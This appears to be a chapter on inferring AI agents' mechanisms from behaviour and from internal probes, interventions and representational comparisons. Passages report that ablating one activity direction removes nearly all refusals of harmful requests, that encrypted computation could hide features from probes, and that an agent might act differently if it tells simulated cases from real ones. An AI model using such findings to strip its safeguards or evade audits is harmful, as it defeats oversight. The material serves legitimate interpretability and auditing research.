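A model can accurately predict an agent's choices using information that the agent ignores. For example, a network trained only on trials where colour and shape indicate the same choice could use shape to predict the choices of an agent that follows colour.

Researchers have debated whether this happens with Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024, *Centaur*) adapted to predict human choices. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. For people who weren't in its training data, Centaur predicted choices better than specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments they compared. The geometric mean of the probability it gave to the choice a person made was about 64%, compared with 57%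 for the specialised models. It also predicted choices in some experiments that were not in its training data.

Critics then reported that most of Centaur's accuracy survived when they removed the task instructions or left only the person's earlier choices. If so, it could be continuing familiar patterns of choices without using the task. As Oh and Gobet point out, each of these studies covered only four experiments. They ran a broader test with eight smaller models trained on the same data. For an experiment with $k$ options, they measured how much of a model's advantage over random guessing remained after removing part of the prompt:

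$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{loss with the altered prompt}}{\ln k - \text{loss with the full prompt}}.$$

Here the loss is the average negative log probability of people's choices, and random guessing gives a loss of $\ln k$.

Across 27 experiments, the models kept 84% of their advantage without the instructions. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of the stimuli and results with vague phrases such as "some points", $R$ fell to −0.12. With only the choice history, it fell to −0.26. So past choices alone were not enough for these models in general, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the criticism. But the models made little use of the instructions, so they might at first predict much the same choices for someone told to win points as for someone told to lose them.

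A model that lacked information could guess at random and score zero, so the negative scores mean that the altered prompts misled the models. The models had never trained on prompts like these, and the unfamiliar wording may account for part of the drop in scores. Training new models on the altered prompts would give a better estimate of how well models can predict from the choice history alone.

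Results from small models also show that an accuracy score is weak evidence of how a model works. With suitable training settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur's accuracy in predicting new people's behaviour in familiar experiments. Among the eight main models, average losses for such people differed by only 0.028 nats. In 18 new experiments, the range was 0.244 nats, and larger models generally did better. Models that perform similarly in familiar experiments can therefore perform quite differently in new ones.

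Oh and Gobet recommend using these models to estimate how predictable behaviour is, rather than to explain it. This would also help with a trained AI agent. If a flexible network predicts the agent's choices much better than the "colour only" model does, the analyst knows the colour-only model is missing something, even if they can't interpret the network.

### How much the analyst's choices still matter

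Automated methods make the analyst less dependent on a short list of ideas. A person who had considered only "repeats rewarded choices" and "plans ahead" might never have thought of clockwise wall-following. The hybrid models can test a broad class of explanations without anyone having to list each one. For finding behaviour that the existing candidates fail to predict, these methods are clearly better than writing every model by hand.

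More data can correct some of their built-in preferences but not others. It can correct an expectation that comes from the training population, though sometimes slowly. After ten moves to the left and no others, the ideal observer accustomed to random agents would still give another left move a probability of only 52%, but after 100 it would give 90%. If the right model is a blend, a search that bans blended models will never propose it, however much data is available. Jagadish and colleagues make the same point about the language used to describe experiments, writing that "No search procedure can discover what the representation forbids." When two models behave identically, a preference for simplicity settles the choice between them, and collecting more data won't change that.

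A search's hidden preference for some candidates can be harder to notice than a gap in a written list of them. The analyst can look for it by repeating the search with different penalties, starting models, language models and training populations, and keeping only the conclusions that hold throughout. The three runs of AUTO-PSYCH were a limited version of this test, because they varied only the data and the programs that the search happened to try. Even so, their conclusions differed on whether people compare sequences with a prototype. But participants across the experiments tended to judge sequences with more alternations as more random, and any adequate model has to reproduce that.

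The analyst should also run the search on agents built to violate the search's biases, such as a value learner that stores the sum and difference of two values instead of the values themselves. If the search finds two separate values, its bias toward simple updates has produced the wrong answer about what the agent stores, even though its predictions are right. Jagadish and colleagues suggest requiring candidate programs to predict brain recordings as well as choices, since programs that behave identically may predict different internal activity. An analyst with access to an artificial agent's network can measure that activity directly.

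## Checking behavioural conclusions against the inside of a network

Anderson thought that only physiological evidence could settle a dispute about the format of a representation. An analyst with access to an artificial agent's network can get much better evidence than physiologists usually can. The analyst can record every unit, repeat a trial exactly and change the activity directly, and so check whether the network works as the agent's behaviour suggested. The methods for reading a network also produce errors, which behavioural evidence can help to correct.

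### Probes and interventions

If the colour-or-shape agent's choices suggest that it uses colour, an analyst can look for colour inside the network by recording a layer's activity on many trials and training a probe to predict from it which side the red object is on. If the probe succeeds on new trials, the layer carries that information. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activity, so its success shows that the information is easy to extract. A more flexible probe may itself do some of the processing needed to locate the red object. With enough training, it could find the object in the raw image, before the network has processed anything.

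An interchange intervention tests whether the agent uses the information. The analyst shows the agent a red ball on the left and a blue ball on the right, and saves the activity of chosen units. They then swap the balls, run the agent again and overwrite those units with the saved activity. If the agent now goes left, towards the blue ball, the units carry something that affects its choice.

The units might hold only the decision to go left, so the analyst should also save activity from a trial with two red objects, in which the agent went left for the round one. If this activity also sends the agent left, the units probably hold the decision and not the colour.

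### Information distance

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, show how to calculate whether an experiment could establish a claim about a network's mechanism, and the minimum number of trials it would take. Their measure extends the earlier calculation for the colour-or-shape agent, in which each conflict trial added an average of 1.76 nats of evidence for "colour" over "shape". Let $\theta$ be the true mechanism, and let $\theta'$ be any mechanism for which the claim is false. On each trial the analyst chooses an action $a$, such as an input to present or a unit to record, and $P^a_\theta$ is the distribution of the result. If a fraction $w_a$ of the trials uses action $a$, the information distance is

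$$D^* = \max_{w}\; \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right).$$

The inner part finds the false mechanism that is hardest to exclude, and the outer part chooses the mix of trials that makes that mechanism as easy as possible to exclude.

Suppose the analyst wants a procedure that yields a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$. If $D^*$ is zero, the procedure will also yield the true claim with probability at most $\alpha$, however many trials it uses. If $D^*$ is positive, a procedure that is certain to yield the true claim eventually needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and only the two candidates "colour" and "shape", this minimum is 3.00/1.76, or 1.7 conflict trials. With only congruent trials, $D^*$ is zero. Like identifiability, these limits depend on which rival mechanisms the analyst allows.

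He and colleagues' clearest example is a pair of networks, each with four units that are either on or off.

- **The recurrent network.** Each unit reads the other three and reports whether an odd number of them are on. The four units are right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time.
- **The feed-forward chain.** Signals travel in one direction only. The first unit is a coin toss, and each later unit copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time.

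The analyst uses unit 1 as the input and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network and unit 3 of the chain. In the chain, the output is a copy of a copy of the input. In the recurrent network, units 2, 3 and 4 each combine the input with two other units, and unit 1 then combines their values. The starting value of every unit except the input enters this calculation twice and cancels out, so the output is again a noisy copy of the input.

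The amount of noise also matches. A unit that is right with probability $p$ has fidelity $2p - 1$, and the fidelities of the units involved multiply. For the recurrent network the product is 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70, and for the chain it is 0.394 × 0.394. Both equal 0.155, so in both networks the output matches the input 57.8% of the time. At this delay the input and output have the same relationship in both networks, so $D^*$ is zero and the analyst cannot tell which network they have, however many trials they run.

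Recording one interior unit changes this, because after one step unit 2 of the chain is a copy of the input, while unit 2 of the recurrent network indicates whether an odd number of units 1, 3 and 4 were on. He and colleagues calculate that recording unit 2 gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, even if the recording is wrong 10% of the time. Nearly all the evidence from unit 2 comes from the half of the starting states in which the two networks should do opposite things, so using only those states would reduce the number of trials to about nine. Recording all four units takes about four trials.

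The analyst could also have told this pair apart from behaviour by observing the output for longer. The signal in the recurrent network circulates, so its output matches the output two steps later 57.8% of the time, whereas in the chain the two outputs are unrelated. Reading the output twice on every trial would distinguish the networks at odds of 20 to 1 in about 250 trials. But He and colleagues prove that for any recurrent network and any delay the analyst chooses, there is a feed-forward network that behaves the same way, so a different chain would match the recurrent network at a longer delay.

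Incomplete recordings can fail in the same way. If two units in a network are unrecorded, recordings of the others depend only on the product of the hidden units' fidelities, however long the recordings run. The analyst had this problem with the agent opening a box, because its choices depended only on the product of its consistency, belief and values. Setting one of the hidden units by hand, even once, distinguishes networks with the same product.

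### Same accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six binary digits and report after each one whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate, so each network, like the agent that counts red lights, must distinguish odd from even somewhere inside. The researchers wanted to know how many of each network's six hidden units carried the distinction.

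After a network read three digits, the researchers replaced the activity of some of its units with the activity those units had after a different set of three digits. The network then read three more digits and answered. The intervention succeeded if the answer was correct for the digits that supplied the new activity. The circuit size is the smallest number of units the researchers had to overwrite for the intervention to succeed more than 90% of the time. It was two in 10 of the networks, three in 19 and four in the remaining one.

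These counts may exaggerate how much the networks differ, because they depend on a 90% threshold. If the best pair of units succeeds 91% of the time in one network and 89% in another, the first has a circuit size of two and the second has at least three, although the networks are nearly alike. In one network, the count fell from four to three between two points in training because the best set of three units crossed the threshold. The network's accuracy was 100% at both points.

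A claim also requires more evidence when the true success rate is closer to the threshold. To show that a particular set of units succeeds more than 90% of the time, an analyst needs at least 180 interventions on average if the true rate is 95%, but about 5,200 if it is 91%. In practice, the audits by He and colleagues used between 3.5 and 19 times the theoretical minimum number of interventions.

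They found similar differences in language models. One task was to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". They intervened on attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. GPT-2 small needed three of its 144 heads, while five models with the same architecture needed two each. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. The five models differed from one another only in their random seeds. At a threshold of 90% they all needed the same number of heads, but at 95% some needed two and others three. The evidence that the seed alone changes the circuit therefore depends on the threshold.

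The researchers then audited seven newer models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit, they registered the claims they would test and how many interventions they expected to need. They established 220 of 223 claims of the form "at most $k$ heads are enough", using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of these counts fell in the predicted range. To recall capital cities, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed exactly three. All three models answered at least 99.9% of the questions correctly.

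Even with full access to the network, showing that no smaller set of heads is enough takes far more work than showing that a particular set is. One successful pair proves that two heads are enough, but proving that a single head isn't means ruling out every head in the model, which took about 1,000 interventions. Ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000.

He and colleagues also studied why models refuse harmful requests. In five models, they used 120 to 200 interventions to establish that refusal depends on a single direction in the activity, meaning one weighted sum of the units. Removing that direction reduced the share of harmful requests the models refused from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. An auditor who only counted refusals would not have learned that such a small change could remove nearly all of them.

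### Traces of earlier training

Two networks can also keep different internal activity because they learned the same things in a different order. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits. In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

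Mutlu compared their activity using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method tabulates how similarly each network represents every pair of inputs, then compares the two networks' tables. CKA equals 1 if the tables are identical except for scale. The matched pairs had an average CKA of 0.861 over two layers. The difference didn't shrink with more training. In a longer experiment with five pairs, CKA was 0.810 after 50,000 steps on the shared images.

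However, the 16 pairs matched only in accuracy, and the two networks in a pair still gave different answers for about 3% of the images. Across all 20 pairs, after 10,000 shared steps, the two networks made errors on 1.4% and 1.5% of images on average, and disagreed on 2.7%. Two networks can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so they must have disagreed on almost every image that either got wrong. Comparing their answers image by image would have told them apart without any internal measurement.

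The networks held much the same information about the digits. Mutlu froze them and trained new linear probes on one layer. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, the average difference in probe accuracy between the two training orders was 0.09 percentage points. The study is therefore good evidence that networks with similar accuracy can arrange their information differently, as Braun and colleagues proved for linear networks. It is weaker evidence about networks that behave identically.

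### Looking for a belief that behaviour predicts

An internal check is more convincing when the behavioural model predicts in advance what the analyst should find. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) describes a foraging task in which food appears and disappears unseen in two boxes. Each box displays a colour that hints unreliably at whether it contains food. The agent can walk between the boxes and open them, but both actions carry a penalty.

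Their method, like Kwon and colleagues' method for the firefly game, infers the agent's beliefs, costs and rewards from its actions. Their simulated agent wrongly assumes that food arrives in the first box with a probability of 20% per time step and disappears with a probability of 10%. The true figures are 15% and 5%.

The fitted model then gives the agent's belief at every moment. Just after the agent opens the first box, it knows the box is empty. If the colour hints are left out of the calculation, the agent's probability that the box contains food rises to 20% after one step, 34% after two and 44% after three. With the correct figures, it would be 15%, 27% and 37%. The analyst can therefore search the network's activity for the agent's mistaken estimate and check whether it fits the activity better than the correct one does.

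*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) combines this method with an analysis of neural activity. Pitkow, one of the researchers, explains in a seminar abstract that they trained a neural network on a more general version of the foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and then recovered the properties of the network that implemented those beliefs. In Medical Xpress (2020), Pitkow describes the test as whether the modelled thoughts and the activity representing them change in parallel.

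Parallel changes are good evidence that the network contains the information needed for the belief. They don't fully show that it computes the belief, because the belief depends only on when the agent last opened a box and which colours it has seen since. If the network only remembered those events, a flexible probe could still reconstruct the belief at every step. A stronger test would be to change the activity that seems to encode the belief and check whether the agent opens the box sooner.

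Networks can develop something like beliefs without anyone training them to. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* describes recurrent networks that learned only to estimate future reward. In one task, rewards were either small or large in blocks of five trials, and the network could tell which type of block it was in only from the rewards. Training made the networks' activity more belief-like. But the paper also shows that an agent can perform such tasks optimally without computing beliefs explicitly. Optimal behaviour in one task is therefore weak evidence that an agent computes beliefs, and measuring its internal activity can help determine whether it does.

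In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that were free to move between sources of food. The task variables they decoded from the monkeys' brain activity predicted the next choice better than the true values of those variables did, as we would expect if the monkeys acted on their own imperfect estimates.

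### Mistaken maps and mistaken moves

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested whether errors in an agent's internal map of a maze could explain its failures there. The agent was OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, which received each maze as text. The researchers trained probes to predict the contents of every square from the model's activity just before it began to reason, then combined the predictions into a map. In mazes 11 squares wide, a flexible probe identified 76% of the squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear one.

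On average, 57.9% of the agent's mistaken moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been right. The figure varied from 37% to 88%, depending on how many walls the mazes had. This supports the idea that many of the failures came from a poor map, but the percentage probably overstates how many. In an open maze, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so a mistaken move can be optimal on a wrong map by chance.

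The agent's moves also fitted the true maze slightly better than the decoded map. Averaged over maze sizes, about 87% were optimal in the true maze and 82.5% on the decoded map. If the agent had been acting on the decoded map, we would expect the opposite. It probably had more accurate information than the probe extracted.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model in a maze with a key and a locked door. They measured how much value the agent loses by its own standards when it makes a move. Let $q$ be the decoded probabilities of the possible states, $T(s,a)$ the state that action $a$ leads to, and $g$ the value that the agent seems to give each state, inferred from its choices. The belief–action gap for action $a$ is

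$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

For example, suppose the probe gives a 70% probability that the agent thinks it is in one corridor and 30% that it thinks it is in another. Going left is worth 2 in the first corridor and nothing in the second, while going right is worth 1 in both. On average, left is worth 1.4 and right is worth 1, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.4.

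The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. After reasoning, however, the probes decoded the state less accurately, and the decoded probabilities were more spread out. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

This conclusion depends heavily on the inferred values. The model of the agent's values correctly predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four moves. Much of the initial gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the agent's values, and the gap may have narrowed partly because that estimate improved.

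Okcu and colleagues also tested whether they could control the agent's choice by changing information that a probe can read. They chose a place in the network where a probe could detect how decided the model was, and pushed the activity there in a direction associated with a particular move. This produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing in a random direction. Replacing all the activity in the last 12 words or word fragments of the reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases. Adding a sentence to the reasoning which said that the model's second choice was correct changed the preferred move in at least 62.5% of cases, even when the model was already confident. The model may still use the information that the probe reads, even though changing the activity usually failed, because that information may be spread over other layers. In the earlier maze study, replacing activity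 in one layer had no effect, but replacing it in every layer at once did have an effect.

### When internal comparisons go wrong

Jagadish and colleagues suggest that candidate programs should predict both choices and brain recordings. This assumes that the best predictor of neural activity has the right mechanism. Han, Poggio and Cheung tested this assumption in *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023) by using known networks in place of a brain. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of a target network and compared them with six candidates. One candidate had the same architecture as the target and, in all but one case, different starting weights.

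A standard method uses linear regression to predict the target's activity from the candidate's. It identified the right architecture for most layers, but for some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the best predictor was a recurrent network called CORnet-S. A neuroscientist who had recorded the same activity in a brain area could have concluded that the area was recurrent. CKA always ranked the right architecture first, but some of the wrong ones came close.

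The results were worse when no candidate exactly matched the target's architecture. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks, which process small patches of an image, with 14 transformers, which use attention to combine distant parts. They tested which group was more similar to a target from one of the groups. The scores overlapped in most layers, and for seven layers of one transformer, CKA scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Using natural images and recording more units both helped. An analyst usually knows an artificial agent's architecture, but would have the same difficulty deciding which of several fitted models works like the agent inside.

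*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated zebrafish whose circuit was completely known. The fish turns to follow moving patterns. A language model wrote and revised programs to predict the activity of 36 neural units from their past activity and the signals from the eyes. The best program had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods.

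But this program had the wrong mechanism. In the real circuit, one group of neurons responds to signals from another group that receives input from the eyes. The program made little use of these connections and mostly predicted the neurons' activity from their own past activity. Its predictions were good for new recordings with the patterns it was trained on, but poor for a combination of movements that was not in its training data. When the researchers gave the search information about which neurons were connected, but not how strongly, the best program correctly recovered the excitatory and inhibitory connections. The error in its connections fell more than 30-fold, and its predictions for the new combination were much better.

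Internal measurements can also draw attention to the wrong features. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two features of its input, an easy one that depends on a weighted sum and a hard one that doesn't. It reported both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variation in activity in the layer just before the output, and the hard feature for only about 5%. One reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the difference.

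This imbalance can mislead anyone who judges a feature's importance by how much activity it explains. A network that had learned both features looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature, and very different from one that had learned only the hard feature. Interventions alone don't solve the problem, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the effects of others.

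Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible. If the colour-or-shape agent found colour easy and shape hard, an analyst looking at its internal activity might see only colour. But if the agent usually chose the round object when both were red, the analyst would know that it used shape and could keep looking for a representation of shape.

In principle, an agent could use a feature that no simple probe can detect. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. An agent that worked this way could use a feature at every step while its activity looked like noise. The method is too slow for many practical purposes, so a trained network is unlikely to work this way, but the possibility means that a failed probe can't prove a feature is absent.

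### What one internal measurement adds

An internal measurement usually adds little when testing whether an agent uses colour, because a few conflict trials, and some in which only colour differs, can show this directly. A probe would be useful mainly for finding where the network holds the colour information.

A measurement adds much more when two candidates behave identically. No sequence of lights can show whether the agent that responds to red lights counts to four or tracks only even and odd. But the analyst can compare its activity after one red light with its activity after three, keeping everything else the same. If the activity is identical, the agent isn't counting to four. If it differs, a probe may be able to read the count, but swapping one activity for the other would never change the agent's choices, so the agent would be carrying information it doesn't use to choose.

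Sometimes looking inside the network shows that the question needs to be more precise. An agent that plays two slot machines could store the value of each machine, or the sum and difference of the two values. In a hand-written program, the analyst could tell which by checking whether a win on the left machine changes one stored number or both, since it would change only one if the program stores separate values. In a trained network, a linear probe that can read the two values can also read their sum and difference, because each pair can be calculated as weighted sums of the other. To say which pair the network "really" stores, the analyst needs a further criterion, such as which quantities the activations of individual units track.

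The remaining use is predicting what an agent will do in situations that the analyst can't test. The two imaginary medical AIs, for example, prescribe differently only to patients who take the second drug. If the analyst can present a realistic simulated case, the agent's choice will show which treatment it prefers, though that choice may be unreliable if the agent can tell simulated patients from real ones. The analyst would then have to look for the agent's expectations in its network's activity, using probes they could check only in situations where they already knew the answer.
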